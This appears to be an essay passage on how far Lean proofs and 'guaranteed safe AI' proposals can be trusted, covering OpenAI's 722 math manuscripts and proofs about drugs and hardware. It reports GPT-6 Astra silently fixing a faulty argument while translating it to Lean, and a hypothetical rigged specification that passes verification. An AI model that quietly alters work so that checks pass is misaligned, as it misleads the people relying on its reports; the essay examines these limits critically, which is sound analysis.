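In August 2026, OpenAI published ten mathematical results, each with a proof in Lean, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes. Its next large release, on 6 October, was much less thoroughly checked. It contained 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results. The model had worked on roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

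Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that only about 42 percent of the main results had a proof in Lean. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but worried about the ones without Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

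When a manuscript has a Lean proof, the computer has checked that the proof establishes a particular statement written in Lean. Somebody still has to check that this statement matches the manuscript's claim. The manuscript's written argument may also differ from the Lean proof.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show how easily a translation into Lean can hide an error in a written argument. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty argument for a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 it gives −1 instead of 1. When they asked the model to translate the argument into Lean, it silently used the correct factors and returned a valid proof. A reader who knew only that Lean had accepted the translation might have concluded that the written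 argument was sound.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which was not among the 722 manuscripts. In one step, the paper controls a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean result needs five and is therefore weaker. They don't claim the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

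A client could have the same trouble with a design, because a valid proof that a program meets its specification doesn't show that the accompanying explanation is accurate. An inaccurate explanation may do little harm if the specification covers everything the client cares about and nobody relies on the explanation.

It would be worse if the formal statement itself were wrong. Suppose the city lets the designer write the specification as well as the program. The main theorem states that the output is always "Ordered", but the definition of "Ordered" treats the favoured bidder's price as zero, so the rigged program has a valid proof. Testing the definition on sample lists would almost certainly miss the secret number, just as testing the program did.

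Reading the definition is more promising, because it may be only a few lines long even when the program and proof are enormous. But in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment, programmers recognised only about half of the incorrect assertions, even though the functions described were short. The city would do better to write the statement itself, using standard definitions that many people have already examined. It should also reject any proof that adds new assumptions or uses Lean's "sorry" command, which lets an author leave a step unproved.

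Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, but two engineers can still agree on what "sorted by price" means.

### Proofs about patients and cities

Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend proofs well beyond software. They imagine DNA synthesis machines that won't run without a proof of safety, and AI systems that design only molecules they can prove safe for people. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general framework with three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof. The guarantee can limit the probability of harm without ruling harm out entirely.

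The hospital would first need a formal definition of harm to a patient. "Makes no network connections" is fairly easy to define, but a drug can cause harm in many ways, and doctors accept some side effects to treat a serious illness. For the road-repair plan, the specification would have to include a requirement about how many firms could still compete after five years, and anyone who thought to include it would already have found the flaw.

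Even with a good definition of harm, the hospital would need a model of the human body. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated, and an effect may take years to appear. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, another FAR.AI talk, compares the requirements of such proposals to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

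The model could also be wrong. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who objects that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. For a drug, an overlooked reaction in the liver is a more likely problem than new physics, but it would undermine the guarantee in the same way. Suppose a proof shows that a drug has at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing serious harm if the model is right. If there is a 1 percent chance that the model omits something important, the proof can't guarantee an overall risk below about 1 percent.

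A proof about a physical machine describes only its design, so somebody also has to check that the object the client receives matches that design. A dishonest foundry might have built something different. Engineers used formal tools to check part of the computer that guided the Perseverance rover to its landing on Mars in 2021. These checks could rule out certain errors in the computer's design, but not a broken component or an accident during the landing.

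Omohundro replies that engineers don't need to verify every possible system, because they can design systems to be easy to verify. He also argues that physicists already know the laws governing ordinary matter, and that each branch of engineering has formal models based on them. This is a good answer for a lock or a digital circuit, but it is less convincing for a drug, because the hospital can choose the protein but can't make its patients' bodies easier to verify. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves accept that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't show whether a molecule is toxic without further facts about human cells.

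The hospital could still ask for a narrower proof, such as a proof that the software controlling its synthesis machine will make only the sequence its doctors approved. This would show that the software won't substitute another protein, but the doctors would need clinical trials to learn whether the approved one is safe.
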